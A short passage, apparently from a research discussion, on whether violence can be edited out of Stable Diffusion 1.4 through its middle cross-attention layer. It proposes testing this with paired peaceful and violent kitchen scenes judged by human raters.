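Weapons may be as easy to localize as other objects, but erasing every knife would also affect pictures of cooking. Fighting is more like the actions that Basu and colleagues restored through the middle cross-attention layer of Stable Diffusion 1.4. But their examples were animals doing things such as eating, so it is only a guess that the same layer matters for violence.

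A direct test could compare pairs of scenes with the same people and objects, one peaceful and one violent, such as two people in a kitchen with a knife. An edit that removed the violence but kept the people, the knife and the kitchen would be acting on more than the presence of a weapon. Human raters would have to judge the results, because an object detector would find the same knife in both scenes.
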